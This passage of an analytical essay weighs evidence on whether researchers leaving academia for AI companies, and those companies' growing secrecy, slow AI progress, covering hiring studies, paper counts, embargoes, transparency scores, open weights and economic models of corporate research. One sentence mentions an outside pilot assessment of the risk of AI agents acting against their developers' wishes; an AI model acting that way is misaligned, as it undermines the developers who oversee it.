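The match is good but imperfect, because the weighting did not cover papers' mean scores, on which the accepted authors kept a lead of 0.38 points. Some of the effect may therefore reflect better papers rather than acceptance itself. Either way, the large companies recruit people who have just done well at public research, often before their first academic job. If those people then publish less, public research loses more than it would if an average researcher left.

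### A thousand missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues then studied how publishing changed after a move. They compared researchers whose first observed move was to one of the six companies with those whose first was to a tenure-track post, over the five years before and after. Five years on, the company group's output of conference papers had fallen, relative to the tenure-track group's, by about 57 percent of what the company group published in the year before moving. Calculated the same way, the drop was about 46 percent in AI and 65 percent in the rest of computer science.

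The baseline was only 0.21 AI papers per person per year, so a 46 percent fall is about 0.1 papers a year, or one AI paper per person per decade. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, across everyone who moved, about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record, plus 1,978 in other areas of computer science. At 0.1 papers each, the AI figure implies that more than 10,000 researchers moved.

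They urge caution about the estimate because the researchers who joined companies had been publishing more and more before they moved. If they were rushing out papers to get hired, the year before the move was unusually productive and the estimate is too high, but if their output would have kept rising at a university, the estimate is too low.

I think the total is more likely to be too high than too low. Comparing company recruits with new professors assumes that each recruit would otherwise have been on the tenure track, but universities did not have 10,000 spare tenure-track posts, and many of these people would have gone to other companies. Professors also put their names on their students' papers, so their paper counts grow as their research groups do. And if the total simply adds up individual losses, it double-counts papers that two movers would have written together.

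The effect is probably larger today, however. Nobody in either before-and-after comparison moved later than 2018, because Akcigit and colleagues stopped at that year and Miserocchi and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, needed five years of publications after each move. These people joined companies years before GPT-4, when the large corporate labs still published much of their work, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the six companies. Someone who joins a frontier lab now probably publishes less than the people in these studies did, but the studies don't measure how much less.

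### Fewer papers or less knowledge?

Researchers may publish fewer papers after joining a company for several reasons, which have different effects on AI progress and can't be told apart by counting papers. They may discover as much as before but keep it inside the company, in which case the company's models still improve and only outsiders lose. They may have switched to product work and stopped looking for new methods. Or they may just write up fewer small results, since companies have less reason than universities to promote people for the length of their publication lists.

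Miserocchi and colleagues counted a researcher's work as high-impact if its citations over three years were in the top tenth of cited work. Five years after the move, company recruits' chance of producing high-impact AI work in a given year had risen by 0.4 percentage points relative to new professors, an increase of about half from the starting level of 0.8 percent. Their chance of producing high-impact work in other areas of computer science fell by 0.4 points, from 1.5 percent.

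This result is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that good researchers stop doing important work once a company hires them, at least in AI and in those years. The estimate varies from year to year and is close to zero three years after the move. Papers also get cited for things a company can supply, such as a famous name and enough compute for a large experiment. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that company resources also help explain their finding that publishing fell less in language research than in other parts of AI. Large companies had the data and computers for that work, and universities did not.

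*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry, and that their research afterwards tended to be less novel and less influential. It also found that papers became less disruptive the longer their authors had spent in industry. The study covers 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies.

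A disruptive paper, in this sense, replaces the work it builds on. The usual index looks at who cites what later:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. If the figures are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. If most later papers cite the older work too, D falls below zero, and the paper counts as consolidating.

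The two findings about citations can both be true. A group's average paper may attract fewer citations even as its highly cited papers become more common, and the six largest technology companies are not typical of industry. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2021) found that citations rose only temporarily after a move, according to Miserocchi and colleagues.

The decline in novelty is the best direct evidence here that researchers in companies explore less, but the measures cover only published papers. If a company let its staff publish minor extensions of known methods and kept the most original ideas to itself, its researchers' papers would become less novel even if their research had not changed. The index also gives little weight to making a known method work at a far larger scale, which is a large part of what frontier labs do.

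The evidence for the field as a whole is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite one study that found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, as more researchers were leaving universities, and another that found AI patents became less disruptive over two decades. The first result suggests that the move to industry did not prevent disruptive work, though there might have been more of it if researchers had stayed in universities.

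### The professors' students

A professor who leaves also stops teaching or teaches less, and none of the comparisons so far would detect the effect on students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied this effect in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024). According to Miserocchi and colleagues, they found that students founded fewer start-ups after technology companies hired AI professors away from their universities. Start-ups are a poor measure of fundamental research, but the result shows that a departure can affect people who never changed jobs, and a small company is one place where someone can try a method that the large labs have passed over.

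The damage was smaller when professors could work for a company and a university at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so they could continue training graduate students. In US data from Akcigit and colleagues, 11.5 percent of academic AI researchers held a second job outside academia in 2017–2021, up from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016. These figures omit most consulting.

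Departures seem to have sped up in 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. The names come from a story in The Information, which Zhang's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026) summarises in Chinese. In that story, Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that faculty departures had risen sharply this year and that most colleagues who had gone to AI labs on leave would probably not come back. Gonzalez attributed this more to access to computers than to money, saying that someone who has used a company's resources would find it very hard to return to a university and work with students who have little equipment.

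Companies are also hiring outside computer science. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal in July and announced minutes later that he would join OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. In September, Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing faculty (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026).

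These cases don't establish a rate. The Atlantic's rough count found at least 80 current or former professors at just four AI companies, according to ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). That is few compared with the 12,000 AI researchers that Akcigit and colleagues found in US universities, but the larger figure includes doctoral students and temporary staff, whom the 80 could supervise. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, fears that losing such supervisors will weaken the West's open models against China's.

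Any effect on AI research as a whole would take time to appear. A doctorate lasts about five years, so students who would have started in 2026 with a professor who left for a company would have finished in the early 2030s. Rapid progress now is therefore weak evidence of how much the field would lose without them. That loss will also depend on how much of a young researcher's work AI systems can do by then.

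## What AI companies publish and what they withhold

Researchers who join companies write fewer papers, but companies can release things other than papers, and a paper can leave out the most important detail. Premise 2 of the argument, that companies withhold a growing share of their results, is hard to judge without considering each part of a result separately.

### Seven things to release or keep

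| What a company can release | What outsiders can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The idea | Try to build their own version |
| The training recipe (architecture, settings, order of steps) | Repeat the training without the failed attempts |
| The data | Check what the model learned from, or train on it |
| The code | Run the method and see details that the paper skips |
| The weights | Run, adapt and study the trained model |
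| Evaluation results | Judge what the model can do and how dangerous it is |
| Unfavourable findings | Avoid dead ends and known faults |

Most companies release some of these and keep others. In February 2024, Cohere's research arm released Aya, a language model that handles 101 languages, along with its training datasets, as Hemmadi reports in *Publish or profit* (2024). Cohere withheld some of the data and performance improvements behind the models it sells. The same month, ServiceNow, a business-software company, gave away the weights of StarCoder2, a model that writes programs. But ServiceNow is less likely to publish on technology it is building into products, and when it does, it replaces its own datasets with public ones. Readers of such a paper get the idea and a working demonstration, but they can't tell how well the method works on ServiceNow's own data.

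Anthropic said in early 2024 that it would publish all its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024).

A company that publishes a model's weights also has to reveal its architecture, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its layers fit together. The company can still withhold the text the model learned from, the order of the training steps and the experiments that failed.

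### From OpenAI's charter to the GPT-4 report

When OpenAI began in 2015, it promised to encourage publishing and to share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). It released its first language model, GPT-1, with both code and weights. In its charter of April 2018, before it had a product to protect, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It expected to share more work on safety, policy and standards instead.

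The retreat from open publication began with GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce false news and spam, so it described the design in a paper but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By August, two graduate students at Brown University had trained their own full-size copy from the published description, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

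OpenAI began withholding model weights with GPT-3, in 2020, and training procedures with GPT-4, in March 2023, though Björkegren dates both changes to GPT-3. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. It did publish many test results and an account of the risks it had found before release.

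Meta was more open for a while. On 24 February 2023, it announced the language model Llama, published the code and training details, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Someone leaked the weights a week later. Meta tried at first to have the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

### Embargoes and extra reviews

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One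 current researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the Transformer papers today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the changes spared researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. A lab could publish that many even under a strict embargo. Suppose a lab finishes 20 strategic papers a month and starts to delay each by six months. It would publish 120 papers in the first year and the usual 240 in each later year, so the annual count would reveal the delay only in the first year.

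Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a doubtful example because it doesn't compete with chatbots, though DeepMind had already become more guarded about it. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, which it released for academic use six months later.

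The Information reported in 2025 that managers at Meta had added another review before members of its Fundamental AI Research lab could publish. Several members saw this as a new limit on their freedom. LeCun, who had co-founded the lab, was so bothered that he mused to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. Meta was also pushing the lab to contribute to products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

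None of these reports gives a refusal rate. A lab that reviews every paper and approves 95 percent of them affects the field very differently from one that approves half, though both could fairly say that they have a review process. Reviews may also discourage people from writing papers at all, and a record of refusals would not include those unwritten papers.

### Findings that reflect badly on the company

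Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that some DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times the lab had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Embarrassment can't explain both decisions, because Google had no obvious need to hide a rival's faults. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

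Withholding unfavorable results distorts the published record even when a company publishes a lot. If a lab runs ten comparisons between its model and a rival's, loses four and publishes only the six it won, its model will appear to have won every comparison.

In late 2025, four anonymous people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, had left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

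Soon afterwards, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should "build solutions" and not only publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. OpenAI also said that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope. That does not address the main allegation, because a team with a wider scope can still find it hard to publish bad news. But the public case against OpenAI rests mostly on anonymous accounts. The dispute has little bearing on capability progress, since a study of job losses would not help anyone train a better model. It matters more for how far readers can trust what a company publishes about the effects of its own products.

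Safety evaluations are a more routine case. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish evaluations on a fixed timetable, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger. Meta's document on Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, but Meta had released the weights, so outsiders could test the model themselves.

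### Counts of company papers

Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told Albergotti in early 2024 that large technology companies still published many AI papers, but that the papers were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. Conference records allow a partial check of this claim.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen noticeably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined ten conferences and counted papers that acknowledged company funding. Their share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year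 of the data. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in papers co-written by company and university researchers.

All three studies include the conferences AAAI and IJCAI, so they partly count the same papers, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Company funding and joint papers began to decline before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the race to sell chatbots, the usual explanation, can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

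A falling share is weak evidence of secrecy. As with hiring, the share can fall while the number rises, and the five conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Company researchers may also post preprints instead of conference papers, as Gnewuch and Ruas note. Premise 2 is about the fraction of their own results that companies withhold, and calculating it would require knowing how many results they obtained, including the secret ones.

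Coakley and colleagues also checked whether each experimental paper documented seven things that help others repeat the work, including code, public data and hardware. They compared company and university papers on each item, at each conference, in each year. Universities did better until 2017, and companies have led in more of the comparisons since 2018. Over the whole period, companies led in 200 of 377 comparisons, a margin that could easily be chance. Companies did well on using public datasets and explaining how they split data between training and testing. In 2024, university papers still led on sharing code at most of the conferences.

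Company papers can be better documented even if companies have not become more open overall. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic work, whose code no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If companies publish only work they don't need to keep secret, they have little reason to document it poorly. Stricter selection would then lead to fewer but better-documented papers.

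Those papers still matter to other researchers. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12 percent of the company-funded ones as highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with no funding. Company-funded papers also cited more recent work than the others did, and they cited one another disproportionately often.

Meanwhile, the public part of the field has become much more open. The share of experimental papers that release their code and use public data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. From this, Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers whose findings others could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent. The estimate is rough because it relies on success rates from an earlier attempt to reproduce the findings of just 22 papers.

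The same data include some information on theory, which the job counts did not. Theoretical papers lost share to experimental ones, falling from 10 percent of the total in 2014 to 6 percent in 2024. Because the conferences grew so much, those shares still imply an increase from about 120 theoretical papers to about 720.

### A transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the use of their models after release.

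The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers made several criteria harder in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies average about 49, so roughly half of the fall comes from adding these four. The harder criteria may account for part of the rest.

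Some companies' scores changed too much to dismiss in this way. Meta fell from 60 points to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Mistral, a French developer of open models, lost 37 points and OpenAI lost 14, while IBM rose to 95 under the same criteria. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

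OpenAI and Google used to publish how they built their best language models, but they have stopped. Premise 2 is therefore true of one important category of results. Whether companies withhold a larger share of all their results is unknown.

### Developers that release weights

Several developers, most of them Chinese, still give away models close to the frontier. In November 2026 Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by parameter count, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The newspaper belongs to China's Communist Party and has reason to praise Chinese models, but it concedes that "open source" here mainly means open weights.

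These models are very widely used. Developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The figures come from a Hugging Face report described in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Download counts exaggerate the number of users because automated systems download the same model repeatedly, but that should be true of all three companies.

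Alibaba has since become less open. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). On 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, but kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so its policy seems to vary by model.

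The Chinese government could also stop companies from releasing weights, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, but it evidently has not considered the risk of recent models unacceptable. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Cyberattacks may be the most likely reason for it to restrict releases, since open models can help people attack Chinese targets as well as foreign ones.

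American companies also release the weights of some models. Björkegren's list of major language models from late 2022 to 2025 has 23 open models, including Google's Gemma family and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and 24 closed ones. But Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed.

Open weights count partly against premise 2, because they give outsiders something to study and adapt, and some developers also publish methods. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model, for example, described how the company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. OpenAI had not published such a description for o1. DeepSeek and Alibaba still scored poorly for transparency, partly because the index gives no credit for undisclosed training data, even when the weights are open. On average, though, the five open-weight developers in the index scored higher than the eight closed ones. The field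 as a whole is therefore less closed than the leading American labs, but outsiders would usually still lack the data to retrain one of these models from scratch.

### Commercial secrecy and safety

A company may keep a result secret because rivals would profit from it, or because someone could use it to do harm. The reason it gives is weak evidence of its actual motive, since safety sounds better than commercial advantage. It helps to ask whether the result would be of much use to someone who wants to do harm, and whether the company publishes it once the danger turns out to be small.

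OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 does well on both questions. A spammer would have needed the model's weights, and OpenAI mainly held back the weights of the larger versions. It released them all within nine months, after finding little misuse. Some critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger for publicity, and it did set up a profit-making arm a month after announcing the model. But it had no language model on sale at the time, and it gave competitors enough information for two students to copy its work.

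Safety is a much weaker reason for withholding the details of how GPT-4 was built. A fraudster has little use for the number of parameters in a model, and could pay to use GPT-4. Other well-funded labs were the ones that could use the details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was the more important reason for the secrecy, though he expected safety to matter more later. More than three years on, OpenAI has still not published the details.

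The safety argument for withholding even details like these is indirect. A rival that learns to train models more efficiently may build dangerous ones sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Outsiders will find this argument hard to test, because a company would hide the same details for profit.

In autumn 2026, staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They judged the speed-up to be substantial. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

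That explanation fits a commercial motive and a safety motive equally well. The information was probably of little use to a criminal, so the case differs from GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld for fear of misuse. But someone who fears a race between labs would want to keep the information from other labs even if Anthropic earned nothing from the secret. The arrangement was better than plain secrecy because METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which depended on hidden evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

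The redactions still mattered, because the withheld evidence bore on a public question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report called it plausible that the overall figure was higher. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been more certain than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below a factor of 2.

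Some outside evaluations involve less redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to disclose how their systems misbehave than how they improve them.

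### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether openness in AI would be good for the world. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argued that these kinds of openness could have quite different effects.

In the short term, Bostrom expected more openness to do mostly good, because more people could use existing methods. The long-term effects depend partly on speed. If openness brings advanced AI sooner, people alive now gain, since some would otherwise die before it could cure their diseases. Earlier arrival would also shorten the period in which humanity faces other dangers without AI's help. For future generations, however, a delay of some years matters very little compared with whether the arrival of advanced AI goes well, so anyone who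 gives those generations much weight should care more about safety than speed.

Bostrom worried mainly that openness would make the AI race closer. A developer with a 12-month lead can take a safety measure that delays it by six months and still finish first. If publishing its methods cuts that lead to three months, the same measure would make it lose. Every developer close to the front then has a reason to skip precautions. Bostrom concluded that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, while openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could be harmful in the long run.

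The worry in this example also depends on the leader spending its lead on safety, when it might instead use the 12 months to get further ahead. Secrecy is worse if the leader is the most reckless developer, because it prevents a more careful one from catching up. A company that sees its rivals' work clearly may also be less inclined to race against a lead they don't have.

### Would slower progress be welcome?

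Some people accept that hiring and secrecy slow capability progress, and welcome the delay. They think that safety research, law and public institutions are not ready for much more capable systems and need the time to prepare. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors.

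Bostrom raised an objection to delay on behalf of people alive today. If advanced AI would bring better medicine, it could have saved some of the people who die during each year of delay. How much this counts depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is and how much a year of preparation would reduce that chance.

People who want AI research to slow down might still doubt that secrecy is a good way to slow it. Secrecy has the least effect on the company that keeps the secret, which already has the result. It does more to slow others, including academics who study why models work or how they fail and need to know how those models were trained. Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm, told Hemmadi that less sharing had "real implications for progress", and Hemmadi adds that it could make AI harder for policymakers to monitor. A law limiting the largest training runs would affect the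 leading labs first, and it would not require anyone to hide safety-relevant findings.

Delaying a useful method may also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. Companies keep buying chips while the method remains secret or undiscovered, so when it spreads, every lab can apply it at once with far more compute than it would have had earlier. Institutions that need time to adapt might find a steadier pace easier to manage, even if it began sooner.

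## Why companies let scientists publish, and when they stop

A company that pays for research normally wants to keep the benefit, so the years when AI companies published freely need explaining as much as the secrecy that followed. Companies in other fields publish research too. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) reports that American businesses paid for about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, and that company scientists usually publish such work in journals.

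### What a company gains from a paper

Publishing helps a company recruit. Many scientists want recognition from their peers, and papers help them get their next job, so some will accept lower pay from an employer that lets them publish. Papers also build a company's reputation with investors, customers and regulators, who can't easily judge its research for themselves.

Another reason is that companies need to follow outside science. People who do research are better at understanding and using other people's research, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Strictly, this is a reason to do research rather than to publish it, but scientists who never present their work will probably hear less from colleagues elsewhere.

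A company may also publish to promote something it sells. A chip-maker gains when outsiders adopt a method that runs well on its chips, and a cloud provider gains when they adopt a method that needs a lot of computing power. Such a company wants its competitors' engineers to read the paper because they are also its customers.

A company doesn't have to publish everything to get these benefits. A few dozen good papers a year may be enough to attract recruits and impress investors, and the company can choose papers that reveal little. So these benefits give it a reason to publish some of its work, but less reason to publish its most valuable method.

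### What scientists will pay to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to estimate how much salary scientists give up for the freedom to publish. Comparing the pay of scientists who can and can't publish is misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong candidate has two offers, $100,000 from a lab that allows publishing and $120,000 from one that forbids it, and a weaker candidate has one offer, $80,000 from a lab that forbids it. The average offer is $100,000 with or without publishing, even though the strong candidate would have to give up $20,000 to take the job that allows it.

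Stern therefore compared offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral job at a leading university or medical centre, and analysed 164 offers made to 66 people who each had more than one. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the recruit could continue earlier research.

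When Stern compared jobs across different people, science-friendly jobs paid slightly more, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among offers made to the same person, however, the science-friendly ones paid less. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015) gives the main estimate as a coefficient of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, or about 17 percent less pay. The result was similar when Stern left out offers from universities.

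The estimate combines two effects. Scientists accept less pay for a job they like, but open research may also make a company more productive, and the company may share some of that gain with its staff through higher pay. If so, scientists value openness at more than 17 percent, because the higher pay offsets part of the pay cut they accept. The estimate also doesn't show why they value it. A young biologist might give up $15,000 a year for love of open science, or because papers will lead to a better-paid job later.

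Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering and found that they differ a great deal in how much they care about publishing. Some would not give it up at almost any price. Of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, more than a third would give it up for nothing in return.

A secretive company can therefore save money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy. But it risks losing strong candidates, because those from top institutions, and those who thought themselves especially able, asked for more money to stop publishing. An earlier survey of 1,400 young life scientists had similar results, from which Sauermann and Roach concluded in *The Price of Silence* that companies are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. That conclusion may be too strong for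 AI today, because frontier labs offer high salaries and extensive resources, and *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities did.

The savings from allowing publication are also limited. If Stern's 17 percent applied to AI, a lab with 1,000 researchers on $500,000 each could save about $86 million a year by letting them publish. A lab that spends billions of dollars a year on computing can afford to forgo that saving if it thinks secrecy protects something important.

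### When a line of research should move to a company

Scientists who are free to publish usually also have some freedom to choose their problems, and the freedom to choose problems matters more for what they discover. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a university lets scientists decide what to work on, while a company tells them. The university pays its scientists less, but they may work on something other than the intended problem.

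In the model, a line of research is a chain of stages that starts with an idea and ends with a product. It earns nothing unless every stage succeeds. The example below uses invented values and has one scientist at each stage.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k | Number of stages | 5 |
| V | Value of the finished product | $12 million |
| p | Chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist works on it | 50% |
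| α | Chance that a free scientist chooses to work on it | 75% |
| R | Pay of a scientist who is free to choose | $100,000 |
| z | Extra pay a scientist wants for doing work they like less | $400,000 |

Nobody knows before a stage begins which work the scientist will prefer. A company scientist expects a 1 − α chance of having to do unwelcome work, so asks for R + (1 − α)z. In the example, that is $100,000 plus a quarter of $400,000, or $200,000.

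Let W be the value of completing the current stage. At the last stage, W is just V. At earlier stages, it is the expected profit from carrying on. The expected payoffs from one stage are then

company: pW − R − (1 − α)z

university: αpW − R

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − α)(pW − z), so the company does better when

pW > z.

A stage should move to a company when the expected gain from working on it is larger than the scientist's dislike of being told to work on it. We can find where this happens by working backwards from the last stage, using the better of the two payoffs at each stage as W for the stage before.

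| Stage | pW | Payoff in a company | Payoff in a university |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $6,000,000 | $5,800,000 | $4,400,000 |
| 4 | $2,900,000 | $2,700,000 | $2,075,000 |
| 3 | $1,350,000 | $1,150,000 | $912,500 |
| 2 | $575,000 | $375,000 | $331,250 |
| 1 | $187,500 | −$12,500 | $40,625 |

The research line should move from the university to a company after the first stage. A company would lose money on the first stage, so without the university nobody would start the line. W is always smaller at earlier stages, so the university should never take over from the company later. Aghion and colleagues prove that this holds even if some stages are much harder than others.

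But universities are not always the cheaper place to start. A free scientist does useful work only a fraction α of the time, so a full year of useful work costs R/α. That is less than the company's wage only if α is greater than the ratio of university pay to company pay. In the example, the ratio is 50 percent and α is 75 percent, so the university is cheaper. The condition is more demanding with Stern's 17 percent discount, which would make the ratio 83 percent. Free scientists would then have to choose the sponsor's problem more than 83 percent of the time.

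Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's figure understates the difference, because a comparison of job offers leaves out scientists who would refuse a company job at any wage, and because companies also have to pay supervisors. They add that a scientist who strays from the assigned work may discover something else.

To allow for this, they give the wandering scientist a chance of a breakthrough that starts new lines of research. The company should then take over only when pW is greater than z plus the expected value of those new lines. Suppose the chance is 10 percent and a breakthrough would open two lines worth $1 million each. The threshold rises from $400,000 to $600,000, so stage 2, where pW is $575,000, should stay in the university. A company would still take it over if it could, because the stage is profitable. It would ignore the new lines because they are so far from a product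 that each would lose money at company wages.

This is the best theoretical support for the worry that product work crowds out exploration, but Aghion and colleagues offer thin evidence for it. They cite a study of 49 venture-backed start-ups, only one of which changed its main line of business, and they admit that this is hardly a sharp test.

A company that takes over too early can also make the original product less likely. In another of their examples, where each stage can have several scientists, an eight-stage line has a 7.8 percent chance of success if companies take over at the best time, after stage 3. The chance falls to 4.4 percent if they take over after stage 1, because scientists are so expensive that the company hires only about two for stage 2. But the example exaggerates the difference by setting university pay at zero, which allows unlimited academics to work on each early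 stage.

### Higher pay, more compute and temporary freedom

In this model, a company becomes a better place for early research when the final product is worth more, but the high pay at AI companies does not in itself help, since it is a cost. If the product in the example were worth $120 million instead of $12 million, a company should do the last seven stages of a long enough line instead of the last four. The tenfold increase adds only three stages because each extra stage halves the expected value and adds a salary. If pay also rose tenfold, the company should still do only the last four.

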